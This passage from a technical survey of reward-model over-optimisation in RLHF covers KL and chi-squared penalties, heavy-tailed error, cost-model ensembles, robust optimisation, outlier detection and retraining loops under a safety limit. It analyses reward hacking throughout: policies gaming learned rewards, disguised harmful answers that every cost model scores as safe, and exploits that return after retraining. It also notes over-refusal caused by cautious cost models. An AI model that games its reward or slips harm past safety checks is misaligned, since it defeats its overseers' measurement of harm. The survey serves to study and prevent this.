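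The pattern also appears in methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well.

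A developer can use these curves to find a budget by labelling responses from a pilot run at several divergences and stopping well before true quality peaks. But a budget found for one optimiser doesn't carry over to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, partly because a policy can drift in ways that affect neither score.

### Whether a KL penalty does more than stop early

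Gao and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty. The gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty affected the gold score only by making the policy settle at a smaller divergence, like stopping the run early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers therefore ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty, though they warn that the finding may be sensitive to hyperparameters. Even without the penalty, PPO's limit on the size of each update slowed the policy's movement.

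A larger recent test supports this. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold evaluator. They trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on its scores, then trained Llama-3.1-8B against that judge with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold evaluator's scores showed similar reward hacking at every weight. The paper reports that policies reached high scores from the training judge when the weight was "larger than 0.01". A penalty should have the opposite effect, so "larger" may be a slip for "smaller", but either reading leaves the conclusion about the gold score unchanged.

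*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results for the KL penalty. Reinforcement learning with the penalty raised scores from 12.8% to 16.9% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 20.6% to 27.6% for the one with 1.5 billion, and from 26.3% to 52.8% for the one with 3 billion. Training without regularisation mostly brought only modest gains. The paper's method, which penalises large gradients, did best in most cases.

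The results conflict less than they appear to. Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same KL divergence, whereas the gradient paper compared finished policies after tuning each method's strength. A penalty that only acts as early stopping would still win the second comparison if the unpenalised run trained for too long. The sweep by Liu, Yu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the other results, since a large enough penalty should have kept the policy near its starting point. Perhaps even a penalty weight of 0.1 was too small relative to that judge's scores, which ranged from 0 to 9.

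The gradient paper also tried resetting the reference policy during training, which sometimes beat an ordinary KL penalty. Under a safety constraint, though, KL after a reset measures distance from a policy on which nobody has checked the cost model, so the bound no longer applies unless developers label fresh responses and re-estimate E_ref(e) and s.

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large reasoning-model projects from 2025 that trained without it, and calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a faulty proxy can do but does not fix the proxy. One of those projects used rule-based rewards, which are harder to exploit than a learned score, so its success is weak evidence about training against a cost model without the penalty.

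Early stopping is also a poor substitute for a KL penalty when training has a cost constraint. A run stopped at 3 nats may end while the learned cost is still oscillating around its limit. A penalty or a hard cap lets training continue at that KL until the cost settles.

### How much divergence the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average true reward can rise above the reference policy's by at most

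σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to any one prompt. Even perfect use of the data cannot do better than picking the best relevant response it covers, and the best of n Gaussian draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. The K term comes from the same inequality that bounded the cost model's error. Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and a policy that reach this bound up to a constant factor, even when the labels are noisy.

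They recommend letting the KL budget K grow in line with ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Under this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 extra nats. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6, which increases the attainable gain by 40% under the simplest form of the law.

The rule doesn't give a specific budget, because nobody knows p. With 300,000 comparisons, it suggests about 12.6 nats if p = 1 and about 5.7 if p = 0.001, before any constant factors.

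Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label responses to 1,000 prompts, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then selected among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, either by best-of-N or by reweighting the responses with the exponential formula for the best KL-penalised policy. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any amount of optimisation.

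| How the peak gold score grows with M | Fit (R²), 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, best-of-N |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) and ln M fitted about equally well, with ln M slightly better when labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better. The experiments used the gold score to choose the best amount of optimisation for each dataset, so they test how the peak depends on M, but not whether a developer who set K by the rule, without a gold evaluator, would land near the peak. Aouad and colleagues name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

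The ln(pM) analysis also models rewards, not costs. In that model, a response that no comparison covers is, on average, as good as the reference policy's, so excess KL on such responses is wasted but does no damage. Responses that the cost model's comparisons miss can be much worse than average, and optimising the reward may push the policy towards them. So ln(pM) seems a reasonable guide to when extra divergence stops helping, but not to how much harm it could do. If the reward model and the cost model were trained on different amounts of data, the smaller dataset should presumably set the budget.

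The same inequality still applies to true cost if true cost is sub-Gaussian with scale s_h under the reference policy. In that case, K nats can lower its average by at most s_h√(2K). With s_h = 2 and K = 2, average true cost can have fallen by at most 4. If the average learned cost has fallen by 7 on the same scale, at least 3 units of that drop are error. Developers can make this check without labelling any responses from the new policy, but they need a believable value for s_h.

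### Errors too large and too common for KL

All of this assumes that errors quickly become rarer as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit does not bound the average score when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding x, multiplied by exp(tx), grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. With such errors, for any target score and any KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget has an average score above the target.

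The construction assigns a tiny probability to a huge error. If a policy produces an error of size t with probability α, and the reference policy produces it with a much smaller probability q, the divergence is about α · ln(α/q). To shift the average error by 5, α must be 5/t. The table gives the divergence needed under three assumptions about q.

| Size of error t | How often | q = t⁻³ | q = exp(−t) | q = exp(−t²/2) |
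|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 20 | 0.49 nats | 4.8 nats | 250 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 0.07 nats | 5.0 nats | 2,500 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.01 nats | 5.0 nats | 25,000 nats |

With a Gaussian-like error tail, a policy needs an impractically large KL divergence to exploit extreme errors. With an exponential tail, the KL required levels off at about 5 nats as the errors get larger, and with the heavy tail it falls towards zero.

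For a cost model, the bottom row means that one response in 2,000 with a learned cost near −10,000 lowers the average learned cost by about 5. The other 1,999 responses can then average almost +5 and the policy will still meet a limit of zero, at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. This is an extreme form of safety compensation, and the logged KL would be too low to raise concern.

Light-tailed error is less harmful when it is independent of true quality. If the score is true quality V plus an independent error X, the exponential formula for the best policy splits into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), just as it did for cost, and the first factor gives better responses more weight. Kwa and colleagues prove that if X is light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit as β falls to zero. If X is heavy-tailed, the reference average of exp(X/β) is infinite, so no best policy exists,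 and moving to a rarer and larger error can always raise the objective further. The light-tailed result requires independence, which they say seems not to hold in practice. In the earlier Gaussian table, errors that grew with harm were enough to make true cost rise without any heavy tail.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for Starling, 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores looked roughly Gaussian on Llama's text but were ambiguous on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is very little for a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama.

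That is fairly reassuring about those two models, though neither was a cost model. A sample of 16,000 is too small to show how the tail behaves at one in a trillion, and a light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it. However, the theorem shows only that a bad policy exists. An optimiser learns from responses it samples, and it would almost never sample one with a reference probability of one in a trillion unless more common responses led towards it step by step.

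Clipping the learned cost is an easy way to prevent this failure. If the training code replaces every learned cost below −10 with −10, one response in 2,000 can lower the average by only about 0.005. Kwa and colleagues also note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Bounding the reward doesn't prevent ordinary over-optimisation, which still happened with the judge whose scores ran from 0 to 9.

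Clipping also bounds only the learned cost. If true harm is heavy-tailed, the understatement h − c can still be enormous, and the same 0.01 nats of KL are enough for a policy to produce one catastrophic response in 2,000. Heavy-tailed harm is plausible in safety, since a working recipe for a weapon may be thousands of times worse than an insult. The clipped score doesn't reward such a response for being catastrophic, but a reward model might score it higher for being thorough.

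### Charging more for rare responses

Chi-squared divergence is a stricter measure of distance:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1

KL uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, while chi-squared uses the ratio itself, so making a rare response common increases chi-squared far more than KL. For the policy in the bottom row of the heavy-tailed table, KL is 0.01 and chi-squared is about 250,000.

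It gives a bound that needs no assumption about tails beyond a finite standard deviation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π(e) ≤ E_ref(e) + SD_ref(e) · √χ²

In the two-response example, the understatement has a standard deviation of 1.5 and chi-squared is 1.78, so the bound allows a rise of 2.0, which equals the actual rise.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a theory of reward hacking on this measure. They call a learned score a correlated proxy if its correlation with the true one, ρ, is positive on the reference policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true score worse than it was under the reference policy. Rewritten for costs, their theorem is

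(fall in true cost) / σ_h ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (fall in learned cost) / σ_c − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ]

where σ_h and σ_c are the standard deviations of true and learned cost under the reference policy. When the right-hand side is positive, the true cost must have fallen. Developers can estimate ρ from labelled reference responses, and the theorem doesn't require the error to be independent of harm. In the earlier Gaussian table, ρ was 0.71 for the independent error and 0.14 for the cost model that understated worse harms. The severe case had a negative correlation, so it wouldn't count as a correlated proxy at all.

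For the independent error, where true cost starts at 1.5, the two kinds of bound can be set against the real outcome:

| | Learned cost lowered to 0 | Learned cost lowered to −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 2.1 | 89 |
| Actual true cost | 0.75 | 0 |
| Highest true cost the KL bound allows | 1.06 | 0.62 |
| Highest true cost the chi-squared theorem allows | 1.44 | 7.93 |

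When the error is Gaussian, the KL bound is tighter than the chi-squared bound. The chi-squared bound loosens quickly as the policy moves away from the reference policy, because χ² is always at least exp(KL) − 1. At a KL of 10 nats, χ² is at least 22,000, so the bound allows the average understatement to rise by at least 148 standard deviations. The chi-squared bound is therefore useful as a guarantee only within a nat or two of the reference policy. Further out, developers have to rely on an assumption about the tails of the error distribution or on fresh labels.

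Chi-squared can still be useful as a penalty in training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares the policies that the two penalties produce. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, training with a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R_max/β). A penalty that includes chi-squared limits the factor to about 1 + R_max/β. When R_max/β is 10, the limit is about 11 instead of 22,000.

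An example from Huang and colleagues, with numbers filled in, shows how KL and chi-squared penalties differ. The reference policy gives a default answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two other answers each have a probability of 1 in 2,000, and one is worth 1 while the other is worth 0. Everything else is worth 0. The preference data happen to include neither rare answer, and the reward model swaps their values. With β = 0.05, the best policy under a KL penalty gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time. Under a penalty of β times half the chi-squared divergence, it gives that answer 0.6% of the time and the default 99.4%. Raising β to 0.15 would reduce the worthless rare answer's share under the KL penalty to 2.6%, so a well-chosen KL weight works here, but Huang and colleagues prove that other problems exist in which no KL weight does.

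χPO changes one line of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains directly on preference pairs, to combine the chi-squared and KL penalties. Given enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, the resulting policy is guaranteed to be nearly as good as any policy whose responses the reference policy covers well.

Experiments in RLHF have shown only a small advantage so far. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models on a small reward model and scored them with a larger, more robust one, using five random seeds and the best penalty strength for each method.

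| Penalty | Median true reward | Spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no training | 16.37 | – |
| None | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Using either penalty made a very large difference, but it hardly mattered which. Chi-squared's lead of 0.13 is smaller than the spread of the KL runs, though its results vary less between seeds, which would help anyone who can do only one run. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) go further in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and train against the worst reward function with the given correlation, a form of pessimism.

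Laidlaw and colleagues also found a problem that penalties on individual actions did not solve. In a simulator of insulin treatment, small changes in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising divergence in the actions, by either measure, did not improve on the starting policy, but penalising divergence in the situations the policy reached did. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one reply. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, where a policy with a budget of a few hundredths of a nat per step can still reach situations the reference policy never reached.

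The penalty strength is hard to choose. Laidlaw and colleagues' theory sets it at σ_c√(1 − ρ²) for a penalty on √χ², which requires a good estimate of ρ. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best value for their method from data. A penalty that is too strong biases the policy towards the reference policy's behaviour, including its bad behaviour.

That bias can work against safety. Suppose the reference policy refuses a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts, and developers want it to refuse 90% of the time. The change uses 5.9 nats of KL, which many budgets would allow, but its chi-squared divergence is about 809. Chi-squared penalises making a rare response common, whether that response is a disguised harm or a needed refusal. Developers who use it should therefore teach the refusals by supervised fine-tuning first, then take the fine-tuned model as the reference policy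 and measure the cost model's errors on the new policy's responses.

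## Making the cost model cautious or retraining it

A KL budget limits how far the policy can move towards the cost model's errors, but it doesn't correct them. Developers can also make the cost model pessimistic, so that it assigns higher costs to responses when its estimates are uncertain, or have people label the current policy's responses and retrain the cost model on those labels.

### Three cost models and one response

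A single cost model gives a score but no measure of its reliability. An ensemble is a group of cost models trained on the same labels with different random seeds, and their disagreement is a rough measure of uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of combining an ensemble's rewards: the mean, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, and the minimum. Because higher costs are worse, the cautious versions for cost models add the multiple of the variance to the mean or take the maximum.

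Here are three responses, each scored by three cost models, with a limit of zero:

| | Disputed response | Agreed response | Disguised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three costs | −4, −3, +1 | −2.5, −2, −1.5 | −5, −4.5, −4 |
| Mean | −2 | −2 | −4.5 |
| Mean plus half the variance | +0.33 | −1.92 | −4.42 |
| Maximum | +1 | −1.5 | −4 |

The disputed and agreed responses have the same mean cost, so an ordinary safety margin would treat them alike. Both cautious rules reject the disputed response and still accept the agreed one. Neither rule helps with the disguised harm, because all three models make the same mistake.

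Taking the maximum of the models' scores makes sense only if the models share a zero point, which comparisons alone don't provide. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. This works for rewards but would work poorly for costs, because when both responses to a prompt are harmful, it tends to push one of their costs below zero. Safe RLHF's safety labels give the models a common zero without this side effect.

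### Why two studies of ensembles disagreed

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seed during fine-tuning, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators. In best-of-N sampling from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but the plain mean did when labels were flipped.

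Under PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced over-optimisation, and combining them with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to stop it, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. Using human preference data, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times to produce reward models. These had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but those with different pretraining gave the top score to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. On a summarisation task, best-of-N with an ensemble of differently pretrained models beat the starting policy on 90% of prompts, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for the average single model.

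Even the more varied ensembles failed to prevent five kinds of reward hacking. Assistants trained for helpfulness gave about half their answers as lists, up from about 8% in the preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more of the original text, while those trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Every model in the ensemble gave higher scores to the same features. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's scores show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses but can agree with high confidence on responses far from the training data.

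Shared errors probably explain much of the difference between the studies. Coste and colleagues used another reward model as the ground truth, so any bias it shared with the models trained on its labels counted as correct. They also added noise by flipping labels at random, which differs from a consistent human habit such as preferring lists. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar effect in their evaluation, where a judge trained on the same preferences as the ensemble detected less reward hacking than PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences.

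A short calculation shows how much shared error matters. If each model's error has variance v, and the errors of any two models have correlation q, then

error variance of the mean of k models = v · (q + (1 − q)/k)

expected variance among the models = v · (1 − q)

In the earlier Gaussian example, with one cost model and v = 1, the predicted cost met its limit of zero but the mean true cost was 0.75. Averaging five models with independent errors lowers the true cost to 0.25. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the true cost falls only to 0.68, and the disagreement among the models reflects only a fifth of each model's error variance.

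### How cautious to be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They replace the single score with a probability distribution over possible scores, which an ensemble can approximate. An imaginary adversary may shift this distribution in the harmful direction but pays for the shift in KL divergence. For costs, the adversary's best choice gives a cautious cost of

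b · ln( average of exp(c / b) )

The average is over the models' costs, and b sets the size of the adversary's penalty. The result approaches the mean cost as b grows and the maximum as b approaches zero. If the costs are Gaussian, it equals the mean plus the variance divided by 2b.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting b equal to the KL weight β and using the Gaussian version, because a handful of models is too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models. They warn that the Gaussian version can be too pessimistic when β is small. At Safe RLHF's β of 0.1, it would give the disputed response a cost above +20, although the exact formula gives 0.89 and no model scored it above +1. Capping the Gaussian version at the highest individual cost would avoid this problem.

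For a safety constraint with multiplier λ, applying the same argument to reward minus λ times cost gives b = β/λ, so the penalty for disagreement grows as λ rises. This counteracts λ's amplification of the cost model's errors, but it could also create a feedback loop in which a higher cautious cost is treated as a larger violation, which raises λ and so raises the cautious cost again. Fixing b in advance prevents this loop.

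The paper is purely theoretical. Its practical advice includes recording how confident annotators are, because an ordinary comparison label is the same for a 51% preference as for a 99% preference. For a cost model, that could mean recording the share of annotators who called a response harmful.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Robust optimisation defines a set of reward functions that could plausibly be the true one, then trains the policy to do well under whichever gives it the lowest reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that this is often too cautious and instead minimises the worst-case regret, which is the gap in reward between the policy and the best policy for the same reward function.

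Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and the total error in those rewards is at most 2. Maximising the worst-case reward splits the probability evenly between the top two responses, because an adversary could do more damage by putting all the error on whichever response was favoured. Minimising the worst-case regret gives the top response 75% and the second 25%, which still hedges but makes more use of the learned ranking.

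The experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, on prompts from a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. A larger reward model served as the gold evaluator and agreed with the training reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The scores are improvements over the starting policy, averaged over five seeds and taken at each method's best point. GRPO is a simpler variant of PPO that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

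| Method | Peak gold reward | Learned reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The gold evaluator never updated the policy, but the procedure used a stronger reward model to set the initial size of the uncertainty set from a pilot sample and to guide the choice of the remaining settings. A developer without such a model would need human labels for both. Reaching the peak figures also requires stopping the run at the right moment. Both ensembles did worse than plain PPO, which is another reason not to count on the gains that Coste and colleagues found.

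Regret is probably not the right target for harm. If every answer to a request except a refusal is dangerous, developers want the refusal, even if it has high regret under an optimistic estimate of the other answers. The method also adds a bonus to responses with high learned reward and low current probability, which could include a harmful answer that the cost model wrongly accepts. A cautious estimate of the cost fits a safety limit better, even though the equivalent caution about rewards scored worst in this experiment.

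In their work on correlated proxies, Liu and colleagues derive a worst case from the correlation between learned and true scores. If ρ is that correlation under the reference policy, and training lowers the learned cost by g standard deviations, their result for costs is

(fall in true cost) / σ_h ≥ ρg − √((1 − ρ²) · (χ² − g²))

This guarantee is tighter than the theorem from Laidlaw and colleagues that it builds on. In the Gaussian example with learned cost lowered to −1.5, it limits the true cost to at most 6.5 instead of 7.93. The true cost was 0, so the guarantee is still very loose at that distance.

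Liu and colleagues tested training against this worst case in five settings, one of them RLHF with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. Their method had the best worst-case return, which is what it optimises, and stayed competitive on the true reward. A reward-model ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy. They acknowledge that a very broad set of possible rewards can make the policy too cautious, and they narrow the set by assuming that the reward combines known features. This assumption is plausible for traffic control but harder to justify for judging how harmful a paragraph is.

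### Looking for unusual responses

Disagreement among models doesn't reveal errors they all share, so it helps to have another signal. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measure how far a response lies from familiar ones inside the reward model. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a representation that keeps what predicts human preferences and discards much of the rest. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers in this representation compared with those of the supervised fine-tuned model.

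Miao and colleagues measure how far a new response is from familiar ones using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the familiar responses spread in each direction. If those responses are roughly Gaussian, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution and gives each new response a p-value. They flag responses with p below 0.01 and track the share flagged. About 1% of ordinary responses should be flagged by chance, so a share well above that suggests the policy has started producing unfamiliar responses. They use the measure to stop training early, and their training method also penalises the distance.

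How unusual a response looks is an unreliable sign of whether it violates a safety constraint. A policy that learns to refuse dangerous requests may look unusual if the starting model rarely refused, while a disguised harmful answer may look ordinary. InfoRM also peaked at a gold reward of 0.87 in the Wasserstein paper's benchmark, below plain PPO, so it may be more useful for detecting over-optimisation than for replacing the reward model.

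### None of this evidence concerns a harm limit

Coste et al., Liu et al., Miao et al. and the Wasserstein paper all trained policies on general preference rewards, while Eisenstein et al. used rewards for helpfulness, summary quality and factual accuracy. None of these studies kept a separately learned harm cost below a limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* used a learned harm cost, but it applied caution to the average of that cost and scored the results with its own cost model, so it can't show whether caution about the cost model's errors reduces real harm.

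The direction of the error also matters more when estimating harm than when estimating reward. An ensemble of reward models succeeds if average quality rises, even if a few bad responses get through, but a safety constraint can fail because of one kind of harmful response that every cost model scores as safe.

### The retraining loop

Retraining uses new human labels instead of guesses about where the cost model is wrong. People label the latest policy's responses, and developers retrain the reward and cost models before training the policy again, as in Safe RLHF's three rounds. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), developers have used similar loops for Claude and Llama models.

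Retraining a cost model requires a safety label for each new response as well as comparisons, or the model's zero point could drift between rounds. Margins and KL bounds calculated for the old cost model no longer apply, so after each round developers have to measure again how much the model understates cost on average, using the policy that starts the next round.

The policy was much safer after Safe RLHF's three rounds, but no comparison run kept the first cost model. The most controlled evidence on retraining comes from reward models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, with eight random seeds for nearly every configuration. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward model had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold evaluator, instead of people, supplied labels for 1,000 prompts per round.

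After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round it stayed positive at those distances, even when the reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 prompts. Fresh responses therefore helped even without more data. Keeping the data from every round worked better, though it also gave the fourth reward model four times as much data. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

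Restarting each new round from the supervised fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous policy, the model over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold rewards no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Its responses had become less varied, which left it fewer alternatives to learn from. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average but couldn't correct the worst runs.

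For a safety constraint, this suggests restarting from a clean checkpoint whenever people find that the policy has learned a harmful habit. Correcting the cost model removes the incentive for the habit but not the habit itself. After a restart, the policy will again produce responses typical of earlier rounds, which may be one reason to keep the older labels.

Wolf and colleagues also combined the reward models from different rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, neither averaging their scores nor averaging their weights clearly beat using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as retraining on all the data. These ensembles use models trained on different responses, so their errors may be less alike than those of models that differ only in random seed.

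### New exploits after old ones

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tried a more targeted repair. The researchers listed the behaviours that a policy had exploited, built about 15,000 new preference pairs aimed at them, and added these to the original 30,000. The new reward model had about the same average test accuracy as the old one. A policy trained against it found mostly new exploits. Its score on MindEval, the study's measure of real quality, still rose and then fell while its learned reward kept rising.

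The earlier three-response example shows why this happens. A disguised harmful answer began at 2% and reached 31% once the strict limit had removed the openly harmful one. Suppose retraining corrects the cost of that disguised answer, but a second disguise has the same reward, a learned cost of −1 and a starting probability of 0.1%. With β = 1, training raises it to only 2% of responses, so retraining has removed most of the harm. If developers then halve β to get more helpfulness, the second disguise reaches 31%. Each round of retraining leaves exploits that are rarer under the reference policy, and stronger optimisation can make them common again. After retraining, developers should keep the old KL budget until new labels justify a larger one.

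Retraining can also repeat the labellers' mistakes. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, note that when the policy chooses which responses get labelled, a consistent error in the labels can grow from round to round. For example, if the guidelines leave out a kind of harm, labellers approve responses that contain it, the policy produces more of them, and the next round collects more approvals.

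One proposed remedy assumes that each preference probability may be wrong by up to some amount and trains against the worst case. This adds to the usual loss another penalty for moving away from the reference policy, proportional to how much training has changed the relative odds of two responses. The result is theoretical, and the method can't identify harms that the guidelines omitted.

Labels from the old reward model cannot replace human labels. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updated both models over two rounds and tried two kinds of training data for the reward model: labels from the original reward model, and comparisons of the new policy's responses with the previous policy's. Either kind alone gave a worse policy than a mixture of both. For a cost model, labels from the old model would preserve its false acceptances, and treating newer responses as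 safer would assume what the labels are supposed to establish.

### When to retrain and which labels to buy first

Some warning signs are easy to monitor throughout training. The share of unusual responses may rise, the cost models' scores may agree less, or the policy's KL divergence may exceed its value when people last labelled its responses. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' scores for a policy's responses agreed less as RLHF went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Any of these signs is a reason to pause training and label a sample of responses.

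The decision to retrain should depend on the labels. Suppose developers set their margin assuming that 2% of the responses the cost model accepts are harmful. They label 200 randomly chosen accepted responses and retrain if nine or more are harmful. If the rate is still 2%, they will find nine or more by chance about 2% of the time. If it has risen to 5%, they will find that many about two-thirds of the time. A smaller rise could easily go unnoticed, so they should repeat the sample at intervals even when the warning signs are absent.

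The most useful labels for training the cost model come from the current policy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* criticises the usual practice of labelling whatever the policy produces, which wastes labels on responses similar to earlier ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a baseline that instead samples from both the current and the reference policies, forms every pair, and collects labels for the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees most.

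That method would miss the disguised harm in the table above, because all three cost models agreed on it. When developers label responses before training, they should therefore give accepted, high-reward responses priority over disputed ones. They still need a separate random sample of accepted responses, because only that sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often the cost model accepts harm.

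To check whether retraining worked, developers should compare the old and new cost models on labelled responses from the latest policy, using only responses that neither model saw in training. A fixed test set won't show this. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in a live product, reports that each retrained reward model did better on the newest batch of preferences but stayed level or improved only slightly on earlier batches.

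### Paying in refusals or in labels

Pessimism needs no new labels, but it makes the policy refuse more harmless requests. If each of five cost models wrongly rejects 5% of harmless responses, and their mistakes are independent, taking their maximum score rejects 23%. If all five also miss the same 10% of harmful responses, the ensemble catches no more harm than a single model. Developers can check for this before training by measuring how much the models' errors overlap, separately for harmless and harmful responses.

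Caution also makes existing biases worse. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model rejected most harmless answers containing alarming words. Models trained on the same labels would probably do the same, and taking the maximum of their costs can only add rejections. The mean doesn't have this effect, so it is a reasonable default until labels show that disagreement between the models predicts missed harm.

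Retraining can reduce false alarms as well as false acceptances, but is expensive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' guide, puts the cost of human comparisons at $2 to $5 each. At that price, the 15,000 pairs in the targeted repair would cost $30,000 to $75,000 if people labelled them all.

Harmful examples also become harder to find as the policy improves. At Beaver-v3's harmful response rate of 2.45%, finding 300 such responses by random sampling would take about 12,000 labels. Searching for successful attacks takes fewer labels, but the results overrepresent the kinds of attack the searchers thought to try.

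The guide estimates that an AI judge costs about a tenth as much and agrees with people 85% to 90% of the time. That average probably includes many easy cases, whereas safety judges did little better than chance on the harder responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. An AI judge can sort obvious refusals and harm, leaving more of the budget for people to review fluent, helpful-looking answers that the cost model accepts.

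## Filtering and ranking responses after training

Even a retrained cost model misses some harm, and a deployed system can keep exploiting the model's mistakes after training. One common pipeline samples N responses to a prompt, discards those a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest learned reward. Wachi and colleagues call this constrained best-of-N. If the safety model rejects all N, the system abstains.

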